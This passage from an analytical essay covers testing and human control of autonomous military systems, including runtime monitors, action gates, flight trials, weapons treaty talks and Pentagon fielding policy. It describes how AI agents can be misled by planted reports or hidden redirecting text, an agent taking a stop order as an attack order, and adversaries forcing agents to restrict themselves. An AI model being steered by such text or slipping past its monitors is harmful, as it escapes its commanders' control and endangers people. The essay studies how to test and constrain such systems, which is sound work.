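The prediction in step 2 is necessary because a machine may be unable to avoid breaking a limit that it has not yet broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. They distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state in which the limits currently hold, from the smaller *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep them holding indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the machine inside the safe set. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 30 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to respond. It travels 15 metres before it responds and another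 90 while braking, so the monitor must act at least 105 metres from the boundary, which may look premature to an operator watching the screen.

The division of labour makes verification easier. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers can verify the monitor without considering everything the main controller is designed to do, and they need not verify it again when the main controller changes. This matters because AI software changes quickly. When the Pentagon flew machine-learning pilots on a modified F-16 between December 2022 and September 2023, its engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights (DefenseScoop, 2024). Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers who use a monitor still need some confidence in the main controller.

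Even the backup can be too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks steer groups of F-16s and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevent collisions.

A software agent that sends messages or assigns weapons has no braking distance to monitor, so its equivalent safeguard is a gate that checks each high-consequence action before the agent takes it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes such a gate. Before the agent changes a record, the gate reads the relevant data, compares the proposed action with a coded rule, and either allows it or rejects it with a reason, without consulting another AI model. On a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, the gates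 recovered a meaningful share of the cases in which the agent had left records wrong without signaling an error. Cancelling airline bookings is very different from assigning interceptors, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that such evaluations still cover a narrow range of conditions.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for checking actions against fixed rules before the system carries them out. A check that runs afterward can only record a violation, and a check that gives different answers to identical inputs, as a second AI model might, makes it impossible to state what the system guarantees. Fixed rules also make testing simpler, because once a tester has tried an exact input, the answer for that input won't change.

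Finally, designers choose what the machine does when control weakens. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes five operating levels for military agents, based on a score from 0 to 1 for how well people control the agent. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4, it needs authorisation for each action. Below 0.2, it goes into a safe state, such as returning to base, holding position or powering down. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them.

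The same proposal includes an irreversibility budget. Each action has a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for sending a weapons-release authorisation. When the running total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must stop and ask. The budget is meant to catch a series of small steps, each authorised, that together commit a unit to something nobody approved.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

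Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a runtime monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, the same modified F-16 that carried the machine-learning pilots. Over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits the monitor enforced.

Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's, where the basic Simplex design switches from one to the other:

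command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*β* max(0, *h*))

Here *h* measures the margin the aircraft would keep if it immediately began the backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. The constant *β* sets how sharply control shifts. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is 0, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second while the backup calls for 20 degrees per second the other way. The aircraft still rolls towards the area at 25 degrees per second when *λ* is 0.25, but rolls away at 14 degrees per second when *λ* is 0.9.

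The tests covered three kinds of limit, separately and in combination. The monitor had to keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and keep it out of an area behind a virtual fence. In one run, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into the fence while the aircraft flew alongside it. In another, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits at once. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points.

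In these flights, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and on the permitted side of the fence, but the measured force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. A strict tester would have failed those runs, so a pass criterion has to state how much overshoot is acceptable. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth, and the monitor took over rather far above the minimum altitude. The theory also covers AI pilots, but these flights used only a human pilot. Singletary also co-founded a company that sells this kind of technology.

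Fourteen successes is also a small sample. If the test points were independent samples of the same conditions, 14 out of 14 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19%. In civil aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and no programme can fly enough hours to show that directly. The case for the monitor therefore depends heavily on evidence from outside the flight tests.

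### Proof, simulation and fault injection

Testing samples a system's behavior, whereas formal verification covers every state that a mathematical model of the system allows. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes two main methods. In model checking, software searches a finite model for any state that breaks a rule. In theorem proving, engineers use software to help prove that the design meets its specification. Both methods take a lot of work for very large systems, which is a good reason to verify a small monitor rather than the neural network.

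Guardrails includes a proof that an aircraft stays inside the safe set if it starts there and follows the blended command. But the proof applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point with no wind, whose controls respond with a simple lag. The real controls respond in a more complicated way, which is why the force overshot its limits. A proof also cannot show that engineers chose the right limits.

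Simulation can cover far more conditions than flight, including crashes, but it has the same weakness if the model is poor. The Auto GCAS team therefore used flights to check its simulator, following a plan that Skoog describes in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The team simulated every run before flying it, and also used the flights to gather data where the simulation was weak. The main measure was available reaction time, which is how many seconds the recovery could be delayed with the aircraft still missing the ground. The first runs allowed at least four seconds. For selected accident profiles, the team then planned to cut the margin to three seconds, two and finally one and a half, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. An earlier test F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in 22 years of development, with over 40 evaluation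 pilots.

Fault injection applies failure path testing to the protection itself. Testers might freeze the monitor's altitude reading, corrupt its map or delay the backup's commands. These tests can check assumptions behind a proof, such as that the monitor will detect when its own sensor has failed. They reveal little about faults that nobody tried, and the guidebook says it is difficult to map every path to failure in a complex system.

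Faults that the monitor shares with the system it protects deserve the most attention. If both read the same satellite-navigation receiver, one false signal can make both place the drone inside its boundary when it is outside. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants the main concern of this type is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to build the copies differently. Testers should therefore corrupt the shared inputs first. They should also check that a crash in the main software cannot stop the monitor, because the guidebook's advice that changes to non-critical code need only light testing depends on that separation.

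No combination of design, testing and verification covers everything a system will meet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) starts from this premise and treats the monitor as the remedy for what these methods miss. But the monitor depends on tests for the failure modes and thresholds it should use, and on verification for the properties it should enforce.

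### Testing whether an agent understands an order

An agent can respect every limit and still do the wrong thing because it misunderstood its instructions. Unlike a drone that follows waypoints, an agent built on a language model can misread an order. An enemy may encourage this by planting false reports for the agent to find. Sahoo proposes a test for such misreadings, Interpretive Alignment Testing, to be run before a military agent enters service.

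A panel of military operators writes typical instructions in the words they would really use, including changes of mission, engagement authorisations and orders to abort. For each one, the panel records in precise operational terms what it means. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, then prepares misleading contexts with false intelligence, spoofed sensor data or hidden text that tries to redirect the agent. The agent receives every instruction in both a clean and a manipulated context. Evaluators infer how it understood the instruction from what it does and, where they can see it, from its written reasoning. They then compare this with the panel's record:

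score = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ *d*(intended meaning, agent's interpretation)

*N* is the number of test instructions, and *d* is a distance from 0 (the same meaning) to 1 (a completely different meaning). The agency buying the system sets the minimum score. Once the agent is in use, the commander gets an alert if the score falls below 0.7.

Suppose a panel writes five instructions and evaluators count each context separately, for a total of ten readings. The agent gets eight exactly right. It takes "keep an eye on the bridge" to mean circling directly overhead, which evaluators put at a distance of 0.2. After reading a planted report, it takes "break off" to mean "move to the next target", a distance of 1. The distances add up to 1.2, so the score is 1 − 1.2/10 = 0.88. If the agency set the threshold at 0.85, this agent would pass even though it took an order to stop as an order to attack.

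This measure is an average, so a good reading can make up for a disastrous one. That conflicts with Sahoo's approach to the overall control score, which takes the lowest of six measures on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. An agency could fix this by also setting a maximum distance for any order to stop, and by reporting clean and manipulated contexts separately. It would also need several people to record each meaning independently, since two officers may mean different things by "keep an eye on".

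Nobody has reported a trial of this test. Sahoo illustrates the wider framework with an invented mission by eight surveillance drones, and leaves open how to calculate the distance and how to calibrate the threshold. Those are the hard parts, because one evaluator could pass an agent that another, using a different distance scale, would fail. The procedure is still useful without an agreed score, because testers could write down the intended meanings, run the manipulated contexts and examine each misreading.

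### Drawing the limits and overriding them

The most obvious objection is that someone has to specify the limits in advance, and war produces many situations that nobody foresaw. Supporters reply that designers need to foresee the harm but not its cause. Auto GCAS doesn't need to detect whether a pilot is unconscious, disoriented or fixated on a target, because the ground is in the same place in each case. This reply is convincing for collisions and boundaries, but much less so for harms that depend on what an object is or what someone intends, such as the loss of the friendly drone. The Department of Defense calls even defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, "a significant challenge".

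Existing monitors also tend to protect the vehicle more than the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that they mostly guard against dangers such as hitting something or leaving the road. A command can pass all those checks and still leave a vehicle without enough fuel or time to finish its task. The paper proposes checks for this too, but each adds a limit that someone has to define.

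A monitor can also stop a correct action. A pilot dodging a missile may have good reason to fly lower than the software allows. Skoog lists the design priorities of Auto GCAS in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because real emergencies are rare. If a monitor wrongly intervened once in 1,000 low passes and a real emergency occurred once in 100,000, pilots would experience 100 needless recoveries for every rescue, and many would switch the system off. The final test flight of the Auto GCAS programme therefore included checks for unwarranted activations at low level as well as typical accident profiles, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base.

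An enemy may try to cause false alarms, a tactic Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". The attacker feeds the agents suspicious data until they restrict themselves, which disables them without a shot being fired. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. Random variation would make the attack harder to plan, but it would also make the system harder for its own operators to predict, a considerable drawback in a system that people are supposed to govern.

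The last objection is that someone must still decide when to override the limits, and designers have answered it in different ways. Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS has a pilot override. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently. Under the checkpoint rules, however, operator instructions cannot override safety constraints or rules of engagement. Sahoo's agents must defer to an explicit override unless it would break a hard-coded safety constraint.

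Both approaches still rely on human judgment. If the operator can lift a limit, she needs to work out, perhaps in seconds, why the machine stopped and whether it should have. If she cannot lift it, the designers have made the decision for her, perhaps years earlier and without knowing the circumstances. The guidebook describes this as a shift of safety responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

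Supporters can reasonably answer that a calm decision at a desk is often better than a hurried one in combat, and that programmes can settle the question limit by limit. The function allocation for the airfield system might let the sergeant extend its operating hours, require her commander's consent to enlarge the area, and let nobody remove the ban on firing towards the civilian terminal. Testers could check the ban with software alone. For the other two limits, they would also need to include the sergeant and her commander in the trial, to see whether the pair relax the limits only when they should.

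## The case that a test cannot show human control

Sceptics think that tests of a machine's built-in limits and trials of its crew show less about human control than the engineers and testers who run them expect. A trial might establish that operators cancel 95% of wrong engagements in time, but it would not settle whether an operator deserves blame for the rest, or whether the law should allow such a weapon at all. Some sceptics also doubt that cancelling engagements on cue amounts to control.

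### More than a working stop button

Much of the debate concerns the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 promoted as a principle for weapons. Under this principle, people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Diplomats took up the phrase before anyone had explained in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a philosophical definition that engineers could design systems to meet.

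Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin by explaining why a supervisor with a switch may still lack control. She may influence one part of the process while another part matters more, she may lack the information she needs to use her influence well, or she may misunderstand what the system can do. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had made a related point about ordinary actions. Someone with a severe phobia may be unable to leave the house even to rescue a neighbour, and we don't hold him responsible, because strong reasons to act cannot change what he does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they set two conditions for that process.

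The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Its behaviour must change when morally relevant facts change, and also when the people behind it have different reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the condition with an image classifier that never confuses wolves with huskies in its test pictures. It does this by tracking the wrong property, the snow that happens to appear behind most of the wolves, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A test score records what a system did in the cases presented, but tracking also depends on what it would do in other cases.

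The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, nobody meets the condition.

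Testers could measure tracking fairly directly by building scenarios in pairs. In one pair, the sergeant and her software face the same unidentified drone twice, but the second time a reconnaissance unit has radioed that its drone is coming home early, so the response should change. In another pair, only the weather differs, so the response should stay the same. A third kind of pair changes the commander's reasons, for example by adding an order not to fire over a road that refugees have started to use. The testers count a pair as correct only if both responses are right. In 20 pairs, each with one hostile and one friendly drone, a crew that fires at everything would get half of the scenarios right but none of the pairs.

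A tracking score depends on someone's judgment about what should matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms apply. More trials won't settle that disagreement, because it is about values. Both authors also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it, so a high tracking score would not make a weapon acceptable.

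Whether trials can reveal how a complex weapon will behave is an empirical question. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to UN talks in March, that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that nobody could reliably test more complex ones this way. The Pentagon's guidebook gives this argument some support by warning that a tiny change in input can produce a very different output. But if the coalition means that simulating complex systems is pointless, its argument does not establish that, because simulation can find failures even when it cannot show that none remain.

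Tracing is harder to measure. Testers can check understanding by asking designers, commanders and operators to predict what the system will do in a set of scenarios. They can also ask a commander some of the questions that Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, thinks a general must consider before using such a weapon, such as whether staff could deactivate it at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A sense of responsibility is harder to check, since few officers would admit to lacking one. Testers should report each measure person by person, since an average could hide the fact that nobody meets both parts of the condition.

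Testers reply that a test can refute a claim of control even if it cannot prove one. Suppose a programme claims that operators stop at least 95% of wrong engagements. In a trial, 20 operators face one wrong engagement each, and 8 fail to stop it. If the claim were true, a result that bad would occur about three times in a million trials. A perfect result would be less conclusive, because the true rate could still be as low as 86%. The 14 successes on the modified F-16 are limited in the same way. Without a trial, the only support for the claim is the word of people who usually want to field the system.

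Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are closer to the testers than to the sceptics who borrow their concept. They want systems to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, and they leave open whether highly autonomous weapons could satisfy both conditions. Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the machine, which is a factual claim that testers can investigate.

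Other critics, including Peter Asaro, think a person must decide to initiate each attack shortly before it happens. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation taking nearly the opposite position, that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". A trial can show how well a commander predicted an attack six hours in advance, but people who agree on that result may still disagree about whether predicting the attack counts as controlling it.

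### The operator who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the machine's reputation, and therefore the people who designed and bought the machine. A nominal supervisor can easily end up in this position, because an inquiry can always find that she had a way to intervene and did not use it.

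A passed test could make the sergeant's position worse. Suppose the airfield's software shoots down the friendly drone, and the inquiry has a report showing that trained operators cancelled 95% of wrong engagements. If 200 wrong engagements reach operators across the force in a year, about ten will not be cancelled, even if all the operators are equally skilled and careful. But each inquiry examines only one of these failures, and could easily conclude from the report that a competent sergeant would have cancelled the engagement. She also could no longer argue that nobody had shown the job to be possible, because the manufacturer could produce the report.

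The trial may also have been easier than her night at the airfield. If the test crews watched six tracks and she had twelve, the 95% doesn't apply to her, but a summary in a procurement file may omit the difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant knowledge, capacity and opportunity may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

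Their account can also shift blame from the operator to the people she relied on. In their example, a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand whether it will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. But she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check, and if they failed her, they may be responsible for an accident. The designers also owe her a system that she can check without undue difficulty. By the same reasoning, testers and the officials who accept their reports share responsibility for what happens at the airfield, since the sergeant cannot run a trial of her own.

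Another worry is that nobody will be answerable. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in a joint appeal, published by the ICRC, that responsibility for errors was becoming harder to establish. Naming a responsible human for every system would not solve this problem if that person could not govern the system, because they would take the blame for errors they could not control.

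Testers can answer that a detailed record protects operators better than no record. Suppose the report shows that operators cancelled 95% of wrong engagements with six tracks on the screen but only 60% with twelve. An inquiry would then know that trained operators missed two in five wrong engagements under the sergeant's conditions, and it could examine the decisions of whoever put her there. The report protects operators only if it gives results for each condition and names the official who accepted the remaining risk. The inquiry must also see the report, and it may not be able to if the armed forces classify it.

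Researchers could study how inquiries use such reports by asking mock panels to judge the same accident with and without the test results. Such a study could not determine how good an operator's chances of success must be before it is fair to blame her for failing, and people may reasonably set that threshold at very different levels.

### Prohibitions that do not depend on a result

Humanitarian organisations and many states want the law to ban some weapons however well they perform. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

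The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes testing in realistic and variable environments as essential to making human control meaningful. The ICRC still wants a ban "in all circumstances" on autonomous weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, partly because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk. It also expects the weapons to spread to policing, and to armed groups that would modify or misuse them. Testers could at least partly investigate the risk to a surrendering soldier, but they would learn very little from a state's own trial about what an armed group would do with the weapon.

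Under these proposals, the sergeant's system could remain legal, with limits, because it fires at drones. The same software aimed at people climbing the airfield's fence would be illegal even if it never made a mistake in trials. The law already contains a comparable rule in the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before use of the weapons became widespread and which the ICRC cites as a model. The ban applies however reliable or accurate the laser is, because the weapon is designed to blind people.

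Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its statement to the UN talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), supports a draft list of four requirements for human control: a responsible chain of command, restrictions on the operation, an assurance that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Testing the off switch would cover only the last requirement.

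The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final week left the report "significantly watered down". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, records states' reactions. France listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations among the matters still missing, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Testers therefore cannot use the agreed elements to decide whether a system passes.

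The table lists some of the main positions. The American view on thresholds is from the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, and Türkiye's position is from a separate United Nations transcript.

| Party | New binding rules | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for further bans or restrictions | Important, but each state should choose its own methods |
| United States | Opposes a binding treaty; wants more work on how existing law applies | Rejects fixed thresholds |
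| Türkiye | Does not want the talks to lead to a binding instrument | Agreed wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control |
| France | Could support negotiations, but would accept a compromise | Wants more expert work on putting accountability into practice |
| Austria | Wants negotiations on a protocol now | Humans must always remain in control |
| ICRC | Wants a binding instrument with bans and restrictions | Requires limits on targets, area, duration and scale |

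The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. Most states at the conference supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The ICRC regretted the result and, in a statement quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026),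 warned that AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them.

Testers can reply that most of these prohibitions would create more work for them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would forbid the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Identifying those weapons would take trials, since a manufacturer's assurance is a poor substitute. The draft would also have states ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" or can disable themselves, but it sets no specific time limit.

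Tests may even help decide which weapons the rules cover. Before the experts adopted their report, the chair recorded the understanding that a weapon falls within their description because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Testers can examine what a weapon can do, for instance by checking whether one sold for use against vehicles also fires at a person pushing a handcart. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous because of its intended use.

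The two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether autonomous weapons would reduce harm in war. Russia told the September meeting that they could significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to prevent. The ICRC replies to such claims that it has seen widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. Neither has offered a controlled comparison. If a good one showed that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians by mistake as human soldiers did in the same conditions, anyone who objects because of the number of deaths ought to reconsider. It would not give a reason to reconsider to people who think it wrong for a machine to select a human being as a target, however rarely it errs.

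## The case for fielding fast, and who can hold a system back

The sergeant's airfield has to do without its air-defence system while testers are still trying it out. If a hostile drone gets through in those months and kills two people, their deaths won't appear in any test report. Advocates of fast fielding start from losses like these, and think armed forces pay close attention to the harm a new system causes but very little to the harm caused by not having it, because accidents lead to inquiries and delays usually don't.

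The United States made this view official policy in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in an AI strategy for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy gives no estimate of either risk. Comparing them would require knowing roughly how often a system misbehaves and how often people manage to stop it, which integration testers try to measure.

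### What a delay costs

The case for speed is easiest to make for defences against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. A commander whose base has no defence against them gains little from a thoroughly tested system that will arrive in two years.

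Auto GCAS, the software that pulls fighters out of fatal dives, took more than two decades to develop. It has saved about one pilot a year since 2014, so fielding an earlier version might have saved several more. But pilots might have switched off a cruder version that pulled up at the wrong moments.

A simple comparison shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a system would prevent *b* deaths a month, and a test would delay it by *T* months. The system has a fault that the test would find. In service, the fault would kill *h* people a month until units discovered and fixed it after *m* months. Fielding the system at once costs fewer lives if

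*b* × *T* > *h* × *m*

Suppose a system would prevent two deaths a month and testing it would take six months. Waiting for the test would allow 12 deaths that the system would have prevented. Suppose also that the system has a fault the test would have caught, and that the fault kills one person a month. If the system is fielded at once and units fix the fault in three months, it kills three people. If the fault goes unnoticed for two years, it kills 24, and the test would have been worth the wait. If the test takes only two weeks, waiting allows one death, fewer than the fault causes in either case. The argument for fielding fast therefore depends on tests being slow and faults coming to light quickly in use.

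They have a good argument for the second point. A test range can reproduce only some threats, and the people playing the enemy do so only during exercises. Real opponents jam new frequencies and change their tactics within weeks. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt when he announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The January strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators in days and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can respond.

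For finding out whether people can stop a system, use is slower than testing. If the airfield's software assigned an interceptor to a friendly drone once a month, its crews would face 12 such errors in a year, in 12 different situations. The trial of the drone-supervision station presented operators with 144 faults in 96 hours of simulator time. A large force would collect examples of real errors faster, but only if units recognised the errors and reported them to someone who combined the reports.

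Units may not do so reliably. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* found that defence policy does not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about testing. The strategy does require measurements, including deployment speed, how much people use a system and its effect on the mission. It bases future funding mainly on the last two, even though a crew that approved everything its software proposed would score very well on usage.

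Another argument for speed is that adversaries will not wait. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, President Trump asserts that competitors are using military AI with little regard for human oversight. If an enemy's drones improve every month, a defence could prevent more deaths, and a long test does more harm by delaying it. But an enemy also looks for faults to exploit. If it learns that cheap decoys can keep the sergeant's software busy, a rare error becomes a frequent one. An active opponent is therefore a stronger reason to test quickly than to skip the test.

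Supporters of speed add that commanders remain accountable, so someone with a career at stake will still decide whether to use a system. Trump's memorandum bases trust in the armed forces on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", but its specific clause holds commanders and agency heads responsible only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Being accountable also doesn't help a commander predict how a system will behave. An officer who receives a system without test results must answer for something nobody has measured, much like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone.

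### Treating delay as a risk

Hegseth turned the argument into procedure for counter-drone systems in a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026. According to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If another part of the department has already tested a system, they must use the relevant data to speed up comparable decisions. They can give an interim, conditional or time-limited approval when testing supports a judgment that the risk is low or manageable. Anyone who asks for approval and hears nothing for 30 days must notify Hegseth's office.

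A refusal now takes more work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Under a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports. The announcement describes no matching record for the risks an official accepts by approving a system. An official who is unsure about a system therefore has a reason to approve it.

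Reusing test data makes sense when the new situation resembles the old one. Under the memorandum, a service that has already reviewed a system's weapons safety may repeat the review for the same configuration and use only if a material change has introduced a new risk. Suppose the sergeant's system passed its review at a base where two people shared the screen, but her airfield has one person on each shift. The radar, software and interceptors are identical. The system can be reviewed again only if someone counts the smaller crew as a material change, and an engineer reading a parts list probably would not.

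The memorandum also includes a principle that testers could use. In ExecutiveGov's summary, delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel, policies, permissions and training. An official could cite this principle to ask for a trial with one-person crews. According to the announcement, the memorandum doesn't authorise any compromise of public or service members' safety.

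### What the new policies ask of a system

NSPM-11 sets a standard close to governability. It directs national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Like the 2020 principle, this covers both noticing a problem and correcting it, but doesn't specify whether a person must do either. Steerability means "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, which describes what developers do when they train a model better than what a sergeant does when he needs the system to leave one track alone.

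CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the standard more generously, as "steerable to the commander's intent" and "controllable when it drifts", but adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The official wording affects what evidence a tester needs. The memorandum calls for technologies *designed* to be controllable, which a contractor might try to show with design documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to assuring that *fielded* systems are steerable and controllable, and evidence for that has to come from users operating the system.

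Trump's memorandum calls for rigorous testing. It gave the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, and it proposed a national security test range if Congress funds it. Officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether the methods involve operators. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum keeps the previous memorandum's language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

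The same memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, or by about 3 September. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. The update is supposed to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes testing. The order does not specify whether to keep the directive's requirement for realistic operational tests.

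One open issue is whether the rules should cover software that chooses targets but does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat an AI-enabled kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That change would matter for Agent Network, one of seven flagship projects in the January strategy. The project develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". If an agent counts as a planning tool, the directive's weapons tests may not apply to it, even if officers take only seconds to approve its target lists.

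The strategy promises experiments with these agents and sets a six-month deadline for a first demonstration with users. A demonstration usually shows a system working as its makers hope. To test human control, testers would have to give an agent a bad source or a misleading order and see whether the officer using it noticed. Such tests matter more if the Pentagon follows its April 2026 targeting doctrine, because officers would then be watching actions already under way instead of checking proposals one at a time.

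The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put further weight on experience in the field. Its organisers wrote in an October letter that "Evidence will decide outcomes", and that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand or cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They added that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Advocates of joint testing would welcome that commitment, but the letter set no date for operational testing, and a competition that rewards operators for destroying drones would not show how many friendly drones they could have saved.

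Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The organisers also planned to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. Those career fields matter to testers because they would help establish who an ordinary operator is and how much training to expect. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the office preparing the command can already influence testing priorities across the services.

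### Who can act on a failed test

Suppose a trial shows that the airfield's crews cope well with six tracks on the screen but fail to catch two in five wrong engagements when there are twelve. The testers report this to the programme. They usually have no power to hold the system back, so the result matters only if someone with that authority acts on it.

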